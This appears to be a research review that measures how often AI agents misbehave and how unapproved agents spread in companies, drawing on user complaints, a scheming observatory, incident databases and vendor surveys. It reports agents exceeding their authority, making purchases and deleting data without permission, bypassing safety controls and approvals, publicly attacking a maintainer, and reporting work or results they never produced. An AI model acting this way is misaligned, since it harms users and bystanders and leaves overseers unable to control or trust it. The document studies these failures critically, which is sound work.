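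The classifier may miss more than that, because the check provides almost no information about failures in untagged posts. Of the 95 posts checked, the classifier had already tagged 70 as possible failures, and only 25 were drawn at random from the collection. If about 3% of all posts describe a failure, those 25 would contain roughly one.

The table shows the five commonest complaints, followed by the five categories in which an agent went beyond its authority.

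| What the agent did | Instances | Share of 6,623 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 679 | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task warranted | 603 | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
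| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Stepped outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Created needless sub-agents or gave them too much access | 42 | 0.6% |

The last five rows add up to 956 instances, or 14% of the total. (Mittal and colleagues group them with a sixth category, agents that ask permission too often, which is the opposite fault.) All kinds of overreach combined were slightly less common in these posts than agents continuing without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

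The share of overreach may be higher than 14%, because an agent that ignores an explicit instruction may also exceed its authority. The breach of Lemkin's code freeze at Replit would fit either description. Adding all 863 instances of ignored instructions would raise the share to 27%, but that would include agents that only ignored an instruction about how to do permitted work. Neither figure measures byproduct behaviour, because the categories do not separate harmful overreach from harmless overreach.

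Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of complaints to 21%, while wasted effort and premature stopping took up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so users give agents longer tasks, on which they can waste more effort. That is plausible, but the share of instruction failures could also have fallen simply because people complained more about other problems.

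### What users remember and what they notice

Reddit posts can show that a kind of failure exists, but Mittal and colleagues did not trust them to show how common it is, so in July and August 2026 they surveyed 73 people who often used agents. When first asked to recall a failure, only 36 participants described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five categories and reported whether the same thing had ever happened to them.

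When shown the scenarios, participants recognised far more than they had recalled unprompted. Each category had happened to at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the 23 categories, how often participants recalled a problem unprompted was almost unrelated to how commonly they had experienced it (a rank correlation of −0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The frequency of Reddit reports was also almost unrelated to experience (0.03). Cases of agents giving in to the user against the evidence made up 1.4% of the Reddit instances, yet 15 of 17 participants had experienced this.

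Five of 17 participants had seen an agent bypass a security control. The sample is small, so the result is compatible with a true share among such users of about 10% to 56%. The figure also counts people rather than tasks, so it would include someone who gives an agent thirty tasks a day and has seen this once in a year.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious categories as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing security controls most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information, at 4.14. If those judgements are right, public complaints will tend to leave out the most serious failures.

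However, the ratings are expectations, and the researchers did not test whether people caught the failures. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible did. Experience may have taught them that the problem was manageable. Or the group may include only people who noticed their failures, since someone who never discovered a leak would have answered that it had not happened. Only one of 14 participants had known an agent to expose information, which could mean that leaks are rare or that the people affected seldom find out.

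### The Loss of Control Observatory

The most common complaints on Reddit are about wasted time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches posts on X specifically for reports of agents acting against their users or hiding what they are doing. AISI funds the observatory.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the first results. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the researchers collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them as irrelevant, leaving 183,420 posts, which the researchers call transcripts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read and scored each one on a scale up to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5,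 and 698 incidents remained after the researchers merged duplicates and removed experiments.

They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they count anything "scheming-related", including behaviour that resembles scheming, might lead to it or could help researchers understand it. A single action against the user's intentions is enough, even if the agent hides nothing. Much of what they list is therefore open overreach.

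A score of 5 requires clear evidence and a judgement that an ordinary error is the less likely explanation, but it allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about the poster's credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. On 52 test posts, the model's scores agreed with the researchers' consensus slightly better than two researchers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70). This supports the scoring, but neither the model nor a human reader can see what a poster has cropped out of a screenshot.

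Nobody can doctor a conversation that a reader opens through the chatbot company's own link. But agents mostly work outside chat windows, where the usual evidence is a screenshot, which can be doctored. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but they acknowledge that some fakes may remain.

The only incident to score 8 concerned matplotlib, a widely used charting library. An agent proposed a change to its code, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, none of which explicitly called for such a post. The evidence is unusually good for a social media report because the rejected proposal, the blog post and Shambaugh's own account were all public.

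Other entries are weaker. One agent had recommended a system design that kept it in charge, and when challenged it "admitted" to a "control bias". Another wrote that it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". Like the confession by Replit's agent, these statements are weak evidence because an accusation invites them. Data loss is easier to establish than motive. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted an entire production system holding two and a half years of students' submissions. Google's Antigravity, told to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's D: drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute the Antigravity deletion to a misread instruction.

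They found no catastrophic incident, and most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse. They also found no case of a model deliberately underperforming or pretending to be better aligned than it was. They point out that both behaviours arise in tests and training, so posts from ordinary users were unlikely to reveal them.

### Why the count rose

The study recorded 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. People were also posting more about the subject, but posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, so incidents per screened post rose about 2.9-fold. ITWeb takes this to suggest that the researchers were measuring agents' behaviour rather than public attention.

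That conclusion is too strong. The division corrects for growth in talk about misbehaving AI, but not for growth in the use of agents. If people gave agents 2.9 times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, and agents misbehaved at the same rate per task, the adjusted figure would be the same. Posters may also have learned to attach better evidence, which would bring more reports over the threshold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention greater use, better reporting and a change in the models as possible explanations.

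The next widely reported figure was for July 2026. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports over 300 incidents that month, nearly double June's total. The Observatory had by then recorded more than 1,600 incidents since January, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

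"Record surge" is misleading here. July's count was about the same as the 319 incidents in March, the last month of the first study, and June's was roughly half of July's. Unless the Observatory changed its method in between, the count fell after March and then recovered.

This fits a later analysis by the Observatory, which ITWeb summarises. The total number of incidents had levelled off, while higher-severity incidents rose from 1.9 to 14.1 per 30 days. The share of incidents scoring 7 or more rose from 1.9% to 6.1%. If both pairs of figures cover the same incidents and periods, total incidents rose from about 100 to about 231 per 30 days. The sevenfold rise in severe incidents would then combine a 2.3-fold rise in all incidents with a 3.2-fold rise in the share that were severe.

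The larger share is the more worrying part, because growth in the use of agents alone would not produce it. But the numbers are small, and the score is an imperfect measure of severity. In the first study, weak evidence could limit a serious incident to a score of 5, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues meant the scores to help identify cases that deserved a closer look. If the Observatory still uses that scale, better screenshots would raise the share of high scores even if agents behaved no worse. The first study also found 30 incidents scoring 7 or more, or 4.3% of its total, so much of the increase in the share may have occurred before mid-March.

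### Unrequested actions at low and high autonomy

Agents may also be doing more between user messages, which would change the consequences of overreach even if its frequency stayed the same. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines this using 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository. Its broad definition of "agent" includes chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system made and carried out decisions between points of human involvement.

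They identified 12 ways the interaction fails, and all 12 occurred at both levels. The most common is "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked. A student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she could see it and discard it. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his stored card before he could object.

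When agents act with more autonomy, they can also harm people who never dealt with them, such as the matplotlib maintainer or the stranger on the gym's waiting list. Users cannot always reverse what an agent has done. Wang and colleagues note that Antigravity's command bypassed the recycle bin, so attempts to recover the drive largely failed.

Their counts for three kinds of failure show where the two levels differ. One incident can involve several.

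| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user asked | 170 (37.5%) | 91 (37.6%) |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had time to stop it | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) |
| Access or authority given for one purpose carried over to others | 16 (3.5%) | 28 (11.6%) |

Going beyond the request accounts for the same share of incidents at both levels, but the levels differ in whether anyone could step in. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the sizes of these numbers, which reflect what journalists and others chose to document. The second row also follows partly from the definition of a high-autonomy system, which is one that acts while the user is not involved. Individual cases, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, are better evidence and support the same conclusion.

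The third row includes an incident at Amazon in December 2025. An engineer assigned Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which had been granted for the engineer's own role, and nobody had decided that an agent should have it too. This access let the agent bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. It deleted an environment to rebuild it, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

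More than a third of these incidents involve an agent going beyond the request, compared with 14% of the failures on Reddit. The definitions differ, and so does how failures enter each collection. None of the 12 kinds of failure covers an agent that repeats itself without making progress, the most common complaint on Reddit, because this rarely makes the news.

### From reports to rates

The number of reports in any of these collections depends on more than the behaviour of agents. It can be written as

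$$C = N \cdot h \cdot d \cdot s \cdot f$$

Here *C* is the number of reports counted, *N* is the number of tasks people gave to agents, and *h* is the base rate, the share of tasks in which the failure occurred. Users noticed a share *d* of those failures and posted about a share *s* of the ones they noticed. The researchers' search found a share *f* of those posts. The studies give *C* and, for MANDATE, a rough idea of *f*, but not *h*.

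Two equally common failures can appear at very different rates in user reports if users notice one more often than the other. Suppose agents get stuck in loops in one task in 1,000 and leak data just as often. In a million tasks, each failure would occur 1,000 times. If users notice 80% of the loops and 5% of the leaks, and post about 1% of what they notice, they would write eight posts about loops and, on average, half a post about leaks, a sixteenfold difference.

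But people choose what to post, and they may be more likely to post about a leak than about a loop. If they posted about 10% of the leaks they noticed, there would be five posts about leaks, and most of the difference would disappear. Self-selection can offset or even reverse the bias against failures that are hard to see. Correcting the ranking requires knowing *d* and *s* for each kind of failure.

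Most of the user reports come from programmers. Mittal and colleagues drew heavily on coding communities because communities for other kinds of work were tiny and mostly inactive. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the Observatory's cases from 2026. Their agents work on code and databases, so many of the reports describe lost files and broken systems. Programmers are also better equipped to notice problems. One of Mittal's participants used a standard command to list every change an agent had made, then discarded the changes and redid the fix by hand. An office worker whose agent has edited a shared spreadsheet may have no similar habit, so a lack of complaints from offices is weak evidence that agents behave better there.

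The Observatory believes that its figures understate the true number of incidents. It is very probably right, since a user has to notice an incident, recognise it as significant and post about it on X. But even if the undercount is large, the rate of incidents per task could be low. If only one incident in 100 reached the Observatory, its 1,600 cases would represent 160,000. The rate would then be 1.6% if people had given agents ten million tasks in that time, or 0.016% if they had given them a billion.

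The companies that run the models can search their own records instead of relying on public posts. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents acted outside bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. That number is not comparable with the Observatory's 1,600, because it may include tests and because developers could count incidents differently. The Hugging Face attack alone involved about 700 agents, and a developer could count it as one incident or as 700. The companies would also have to publish how many runs they searched before anyone could calculate a rate.

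## Surveys: how unapproved agents enter organisations and how many firms report them

The companies that run the models have records to search, but a company whose employees use agents may not have a list of those agents. Most published figures on unlisted agents come from surveys of managers, security staff and office workers, and the surveys' sponsors usually sell software for finding or controlling agents.

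### Routes into an organisation

An employee can bring in an agent by installing it on a work laptop. A programmer might download a coding agent, and a salesperson might download a personal assistant such as OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking in Melbourne. Some of these tools are free, so the finance department receives no invoice that would reveal them.

Other agents run on their makers' servers, so a check of the software on an employee's laptop would not find them. The employee connects them to company accounts by clicking a button that grants access to a mailbox or a shared drive. Some people share a password instead. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey of 492 office workers and 292 executives, 16% of the workers had shared login credentials with an AI tool in the previous six months.

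Unapproved agents sometimes enter an organisation without employees doing anything. A company approves a sales or accounting application, and the vendor later switches on an agent inside it that did not exist at the time of approval.

A developer can also write an agent in a few dozen lines to automate a chore, and may think of it only as a script. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked IT and security staff where they had found shadow agents. Its *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 51% named internal automation or scripting environments, 47% named language-model platforms, 40% named workflows created by developers, and 40% named online software with built-in automation.

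A company-approved pilot project can leave an agent behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders conducted for Cequence Security. About 30% of agent pilots had stalled indefinitely or ended, and many of those agents still had credentials and access to live systems. Only 21% of the Alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Once the person who ran a pilot has left, the organisation may no longer know the agent exists, which makes it a shadow agent.

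In WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), 47% of executives named IT and infrastructure as a place where ungoverned AI use was most common, compared with 34% for sales. WitnessAI infers that the department that writes the rules is the most likely to break them. But many of those executives oversee technology, so they may have named IT more often because they know more about their own department than about sales.

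### Why people do not ask

Research on shadow IT mostly describes people who want to get their work done. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work that calls it "user-driven fulfilment of requirements", and a review of 107 studies that found that chief information officers vastly underestimate it. They also summarise a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%), and at least 12% used public tools even though they also used one from their employer.

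The 61% is a poor estimate of how many people conceal unapproved tools, because someone who passes off a chatbot's draft as their own work may have used an approved chatbot. It does show how little a manager can learn by asking staff about their AI use.

Okta asked workers who had used unapproved tools why they did so. Of these workers, 80% said using their own account was easier, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. In addition, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools did not meet their needs. Only 6% had not known they needed approval, so reminding people of the rule would probably change little.

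Both studies cover AI tools in general, including chatbots, and neither separates out the motives for using agents. The same motives probably apply, since an agent that does a chore saves more effort than a chatbot that explains how to do it. But an agent also needs access to company systems, and some people who would paste a paragraph into a chatbot may hesitate to grant that.

### From installation to a forgotten credential

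Suppose an analyst installs an agent to compile a weekly sales report. The agent needs access to the customer database, so she creates a key with her own full rights, because a key limited to sales figures would require a request to IT. The agent writes a script that contains the key and produces the report every Monday, and she puts the script on a shared server. When she later moves to another department, she deletes the agent from her laptop, but the script and the key remain on the server. Nobody asks where the report comes from because it still arrives.

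This case is invented, but the habits in it are common. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) covers a survey by 1Password, a password management company, of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. Among developers, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files.

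If the analyst's key has an expiry date, the report will one day stop. A network administrator in the 1Password survey described a worse version, in which an agent's expired credential led to a major system outage. Finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did. (The administrator said the outage happened "last quarter", which the article's introduction turns into "a quarter's worth of trouble".)

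A key without an expiry date causes no outage but is more dangerous. Anyone who can read the script, and any agent that comes across it, can also read the customer database. The coding agent at PocketOS similarly came across its access token.

### What firms report

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, funded by the security company Token Security, 82% of respondents said they had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026) reports a much lower figure from AvePoint, a data-management company, which asked a different question. Other surveys asked whether agents had done something they should not have. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers one by Salt Labs, part of Salt Security, and Technology Reseller's *Critical Blind Spots for UK Organisations* covers one by SailPoint, which sells identity security.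 Table entries in quotation marks use the published wording, and the others paraphrase it.

| Sponsor and pollster | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security, Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Had they discovered "previously unknown agents" in the past year? | 82% yes |
| | | Had they had an agent-related incident in the past year? | 65% yes |
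| | | Did they have high confidence in their visibility into agents? | 68% yes |
| WitnessAI, Harris Poll | 300 US executives, May–June 2026 | Are all agents "formally inventoried and approved by security"? | 18% yes, among firms using or piloting agents |
| AvePoint, Osterman Research | 750 leaders in data, security or AI | Can they account for unsanctioned agent activity? | 21.1% no |
| Salt Security, Salt Labs | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Had they "confirmed or suspected" an agent action that nobody intended, expected or authorised? | 49.8% yes |
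| Okta, Apprize360 | 492 workers who use AI, March 2026 | Had they ever used an AI tool for work "WITHOUT explicit approval"? | 52% yes |
| | 292 executives, March 2026 | Had there been "any AI-related security issues or close calls" in the past year? | 58% yes |
| SailPoint, Censuswide | 333 IT decision-makers at large UK firms, January 2026 | Had their agents performed unintended actions? | 80% yes |

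Some of these results are compatible even though they look contradictory. A firm that found an unknown agent last month counts towards the Alliance's 82%, but it may believe it can now account for its agents, which would leave it out of AvePoint's 21.1%. At least half of the Alliance's respondents must have reported both high visibility (68%) and a surprise discovery (82%), because the two shares add up to 150%. The Alliance treats this overlap as misplaced confidence, but it could also arise because teams that search well discover more agents.

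The 82% figure in the Alliance's survey counts respondents who had discovered previously unknown agents during the year. The title of its release states instead that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents. Many probably do, but the survey did not establish that.

### Why the figures disagree

*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance published five days before its survey for Token Security, reports that 47% of 445 respondents had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year, compared with 65% in the Token Security survey. The Alliance questioned the same sort of people for both surveys, only a few months apart. The 18-point gap is more than five times the standard error for random samples of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The surveys had different sponsors, and each sponsor helped write its own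 questionnaire.

Other sources give even higher figures. According to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats* (2026), 88% of respondents to a Gravitee survey reported agent security incidents. The newswire AAP published a figure of 98% for "disruptive" incidents, from research supported by the data-security company Rubrik.

The survey results differ partly because some count suspected cases along with confirmed ones. Salt Labs asked about MCP servers both ways, and 33% of respondents had found an unauthorised, shadow or misconfigured one, while 54% had "confirmed or suspected" one. Including suspicions therefore raised the result by nearly two-thirds. If suspicions raised the 49.8% figure for unintended actions by the same proportion, only about 30% of respondents had a confirmed case. ITPro's article nevertheless opens by saying that agents are "going rogue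 on a massive scale" at half of enterprises.

Near misses have a similar effect. Okta counted "close calls" together with security issues. In the Cequence survey, agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of firms, but 36% had caught the problem before it did material harm and only 29% had suffered a measurable impact. The Alliance's survey for Token Security also gave a figure of 65%, but every affected organisation reported business impact. The two surveys must have used different definitions of an incident, so their matching headline figures do not confirm each other.

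The word "agent" is also ambiguous in these surveys. Okta asked executives how widely they used "autonomous systems", and gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples. An executive whose staff use Copilot only to summarise documents could truthfully report widespread use, so the 92% who reported moderate or widespread use may include many firms with little more than chatbots. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises are in time to trust phase*, which discusses a different survey, notes that the number of agents respondents reported shows confusion over what counts as an autonomous agent.

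Survey results can depend as much on denominators as on definitions. In an earlier global survey, SailPoint (2025) reported that 82% of organisations used agents and that agents had taken unintended actions at 80% of companies. If both percentages refer to all companies, nearly every company using agents had seen such an action. If the 80% refers only to companies using agents, the share of all companies is about 66%. The UK release a year later again gives 80%. Two different groups of respondents may have produced the same figure by coincidence, or the release may repeat the older result, in which case the repeated figure is not evidence of a trend.

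### Asking people about what they cannot see

Firms can report only the shadow agents they have found. Suppose 90% of firms have a shadow agent and half of those firms discover it. A survey would then show 45% of firms reporting one. If better tools let 90% of those firms discover it, the survey figure would rise to 81%. The press would report an alarming increase, although the number of firms with shadow agents had not changed.

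How much visibility firms report into their AI agents depends on who answers and how narrow the question is. WitnessAI found that 68% of top executives were fully confident in their visibility into AI tools and agents, compared with 46% of vice presidents, who are usually closer to the work. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

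In AvePoint's survey, 72% of leaders who were "very" confident that they could prevent unauthorised AI-related access to data had experienced such an incident in the past year, as had 62% of those who were "extremely" confident. Confidence is evidently a weak guarantee against these incidents, though it may still indicate lower risk, since the rate was lower in the most confident group. The published figures omit the rate among leaders with little confidence.

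Okta's comparison is weaker. Okta concludes that leaders vastly underestimate the use of unapproved tools, because 90% of executives are confident in their organisation's visibility while 52% of workers use such tools. But the questions Okta reports did not ask executives to estimate how common the practice was, so an executive could be confident and also know that half the staff use their own chatbots.

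### Who pays for the questions

Token Security sells software that discovers agents across an enterprise. It paid for its survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who did the analysis themselves. Okta's first recommendation is to look for shadow AI with tools such as its own. In Global Security Mag's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, Cequence's chief technology officer calls misplaced confidence "the exact blind spot Cequence is built to close".

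A sponsor can get a high figure without anyone falsifying an answer, by choosing a broad question, including suspicions and near misses, and putting the largest number in the headline. Many of these reports also pair high confidence with frequent trouble, which helps sellers persuade customers who feel safe that they still need to buy something. The plainest example of stretching a result comes from Zenity, which sponsored the Alliance's other survey. In that survey, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions and 8% said that this never happened. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which treats every organisation that did not answer "never" as having a routine problem.

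Commercial interest in a survey's results is a reason to check the wording of the question before relying on the percentage, but it does not make every result false. An executive who admits to an incomplete inventory is reporting something unflattering and has no obvious reason to invent it for WitnessAI's benefit.

### What a breach costs

IBM's annual study is usually cited for the claim that shadow AI is expensive. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the newest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million. The Ponemon Institute did the research, which IBM paid for and analysed. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% of the sample to 43%, and that their average cost rose from $4.63 million to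 $5.39 million. These figures cover all shadow AI, with no separate figures for agents.

The extra cost of a breach involving shadow AI depends on which breaches it is compared with. Breaches with shadow AI cost $0.40 million more than the overall average, but that average includes them. If they made up 43% of the breaches in it, the rest averaged about $4.69 million, and the gap was $0.70 million. There are also two figures for the previous edition. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) reports that shadow AI incidents added $200,000 to the cost of a breach, while IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) states that a high level of shadow AI "added" $670,000.

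"Added" implies that the breach would have been that much cheaper without shadow AI, which the study cannot show. Suppose 100 large firms each have a breach that costs $7 million and 100 small firms each have one that costs $3 million, whatever tools their staff use. Large firms have more employees, so shadow AI turns up in 60 of their breaches and in only 20 at the small firms:

- The 80 breaches with shadow AI cost (60 × 7 + 20 × 3) ÷ 80 = $6.0 million on average.
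- The 120 without it cost (40 × 7 + 80 × 3) ÷ 120 = $4.3 million.

Shadow AI has no effect on cost in this example, yet the averages differ by $1.7 million.

Differences between countries could produce the same misleading result in the real data. American breaches cost $11.5 million on average, more than twice the global figure, and in Okta's survey American workers were also the most likely to use unapproved AI, at 67% compared with 32% in Germany. If most of the shadow AI cases in a sample came from the United States, the sample would show a large cost difference even if the tools did no damage.

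Cause and effect may also be reversed, because an expensive breach may be more likely to be counted in the shadow AI group. Breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones, and a long investigation gives a firm more time to find an employee's unapproved tools. Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, and many of the others may have learned of it only because of the breach.

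Ponemon acknowledges the limits of its method. As ComplexDiscovery explains, the sample is not statistical, the researchers extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from accounts, and the study does not establish causation. Each edition draws on different organisations, so the rise from 20% to 43% does not show that shadow AI spread within any firm. Because every firm in the study had a breach, the study cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

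### Which statements hold up

The surveys' most reliable finding is that security staff at many firms have found agents they did not know about. Respondents who report a discovery are describing something they saw, and the shares are high enough that the finding would hold even with a good deal of exaggeration. Few firms claim a complete list of their agents. In the WitnessAI survey, 18% said that every agent was inventoried and approved, and in the Cequence survey, 47% lacked a reliable inventory. Workers' accounts of their own unapproved tools are also first-hand, and convenience is a believable motive, but those accounts concern AI tools in general rather than agents specifically.

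The surveys do not support the claims that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents or that agents have gone rogue at half of all companies. Apart from problems with wording, the respondents are not a random sample of companies, and several of the polls recruited only people who already worked with AI or agents. Shadow AI also has not been shown to cause the $670,000 increase in the cost of a breach that is attributed to it.

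The surveys also cannot show how often agents misbehave, because they count firms rather than tasks. Small risks add up over thousands of tasks, so a survey result of 88% is compatible with a very low rate of misbehaviour per task. The percentage will also rise as firms use agents more, even if the agents behave no worse.

It is also unclear whether shadow agents do more harm than approved ones. The published incident figures combine the two, so a firm whose approved agent deleted a database counts the same as one whose employee's unapproved agent leaked a contract. Comparing the two kinds would require knowing how many agents of each there are and how many incidents each caused.

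Even the number of firms with unapproved tools is uncertain. In Salt's survey, 33% of respondents had found an unauthorised or faulty MCP server. But when Salt examined its own customers' systems in August 2026, it found MCP-related infrastructure, approved or not, in only 22% of them. The customers may differ from the respondents, or Salt's software may detect only part of a network.

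## Measurement on company computers: how shadow agents multiply and how they are found

Salt Security's 22% came from inspecting customers' systems, and ITPro reports that the share was 16.7% in January 2026. Inspection can reveal agents nobody in the company knows about, but only if the software can recognise them. Canale and Soulis built an open-source program that searches Windows computers for unapproved agents, and in November 2026 they published a test of what it finds and misses. They also argue that shadow IT will grow faster than before because agents produce more of it themselves.

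### What agents leave behind

The sales analyst in the invented case deleted the agent from her laptop, but the script it had written kept running on a shared server. Canale and Soulis call such leftovers second-order shadow IT. The agent is first-order because an employee chose to adopt it. Its leftovers can include scripts, scheduled automations, cloud resources and MCP servers. Some of these call a language model and act on its answers, so they can create more scripts and automations without anyone asking for them.

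The analyst's script cannot do that, because it repeats the same query every Monday. If the agent had set up an automation that prompts a model each week to determine what the report needs, that automation could have written new scripts. A home-made MCP server creates nothing by itself, but it extends what every connected agent can do.

Canale and Soulis argue, in part, that small tools have become very cheap to make. An employee who once had to find a product and subscribe to it can now have an agent build one. They cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost a third of respondents said their employer had decided against buying software because staff could build it themselves with coding agents. Evidence on productivity is more mixed. In one trial, experienced developers working on mature software took 19% longer with AI assistance, while an earlier experiment with a well-defined task found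 a 55.8% speed-up. Canale and Soulis reply that the cost of a small, good-enough tool matters more here than the speed of expert maintenance.

Agents also run with their users' permissions, so they can install a package or schedule a script without anyone asking the IT department. An employee who asked only for a report may not know that the agent scheduled anything.

There is least evidence for the claim that the scripts and automations agents create go on to create others. Tools that change something, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% of agents' MCP tool usage in little more than a year. That shows agents acting more often, but not their scripts and automations reproducing.

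### A model of the growth

Canale and Soulis put the argument into a simple model. In older shadow IT, employees adopt unapproved tools at a steady rate and a fixed share of the tools disappears each month, so the total eventually levels off. For agents, the model adds a term for what the agents' creations produce:

$$X_{t+1}=(1-\delta+\sigma\phi)\,X_t+\rho A_t$$

- *X<sub>t</sub>* is the number of unapproved artifacts in month *t*, meaning the scripts, automations and other things that agents have left behind.
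- *A<sub>t</sub>* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent that month.
- ρ is the number of artifacts each of those employees creates per month with an agent.
- δ is the share of existing artifacts that disappears each month, because the organisation removes them or people abandon them.
- φ is the share of artifacts that are agentic, so that they can create others.
- σ is the number of new artifacts that each agentic one creates per month.

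The product σφ is therefore the number of new artifacts per existing artifact per month. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially, no matter how few employees the organisation has.

For illustration, Canale and Soulis set ρ at 0.5, δ at 0.05 and σφ at 0.10. Of every 100 artifacts, 5 disappear in a month while the existing ones create 10, which leaves 105. Even if employees stopped adding artifacts, the total would grow by 5% a month and double in about 14 months. If the organisation raises δ to 0.15, 100 artifacts shrink to 95 in a month before employees add any. Once every employee uses an agent, the total then levels off at ρ ÷ (δ − σφ) = 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10 artifacts per employee. That is still ten times the level where older shadow IT settles in the same example.

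In a company of 1,000 people, this ceiling is 10,000 artifacts. At the ceiling, 1,500 artifacts would disappear each month, employees would create 500 with their agents, and existing artifacts would create another 1,000. The ceiling is very sensitive to the gap between δ and σφ. If δ were 0.11 instead of 0.15, the ceiling would be 50 artifacts per employee instead of 10.

A company might not notice for some time which side of the threshold it was on. If all 1,000 employees started using agents at once, they would have about 8,000 artifacts after a year at the lower retirement rate and 4,600 at the higher one. After two years, they would have about 22,000 and 7,100. Both totals would still be rising, but only the one at the higher retirement rate would eventually level off.

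These values are all invented, and the model is not a forecast for any real company. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. They acknowledge that the form of the equation guarantees exponential growth once σφ exceeds δ. The equation omits limits that real growth would run into, such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful things left to automate.

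The model also treats φ as constant, and relaxing this assumption can change the outcome. Suppose that a fifth of all artifacts are agentic and each creates 0.5 new ones a month, which gives the σφ of 0.10. If only one in 20 of those new artifacts is itself agentic, each agentic artifact produces 0.025 agentic successors a month, while 5% of agentic artifacts disappear. Agentic artifacts then disappear faster than they create agentic successors, so the total levels off despite starting above the threshold. Anyone measuring σ would also need to record what kind of artifacts the agentic ones create.

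The model also simplifies by counting abandonment as retirement. An abandoned script such as the analyst's drops out of its total but remains a security risk if it still holds a working key.

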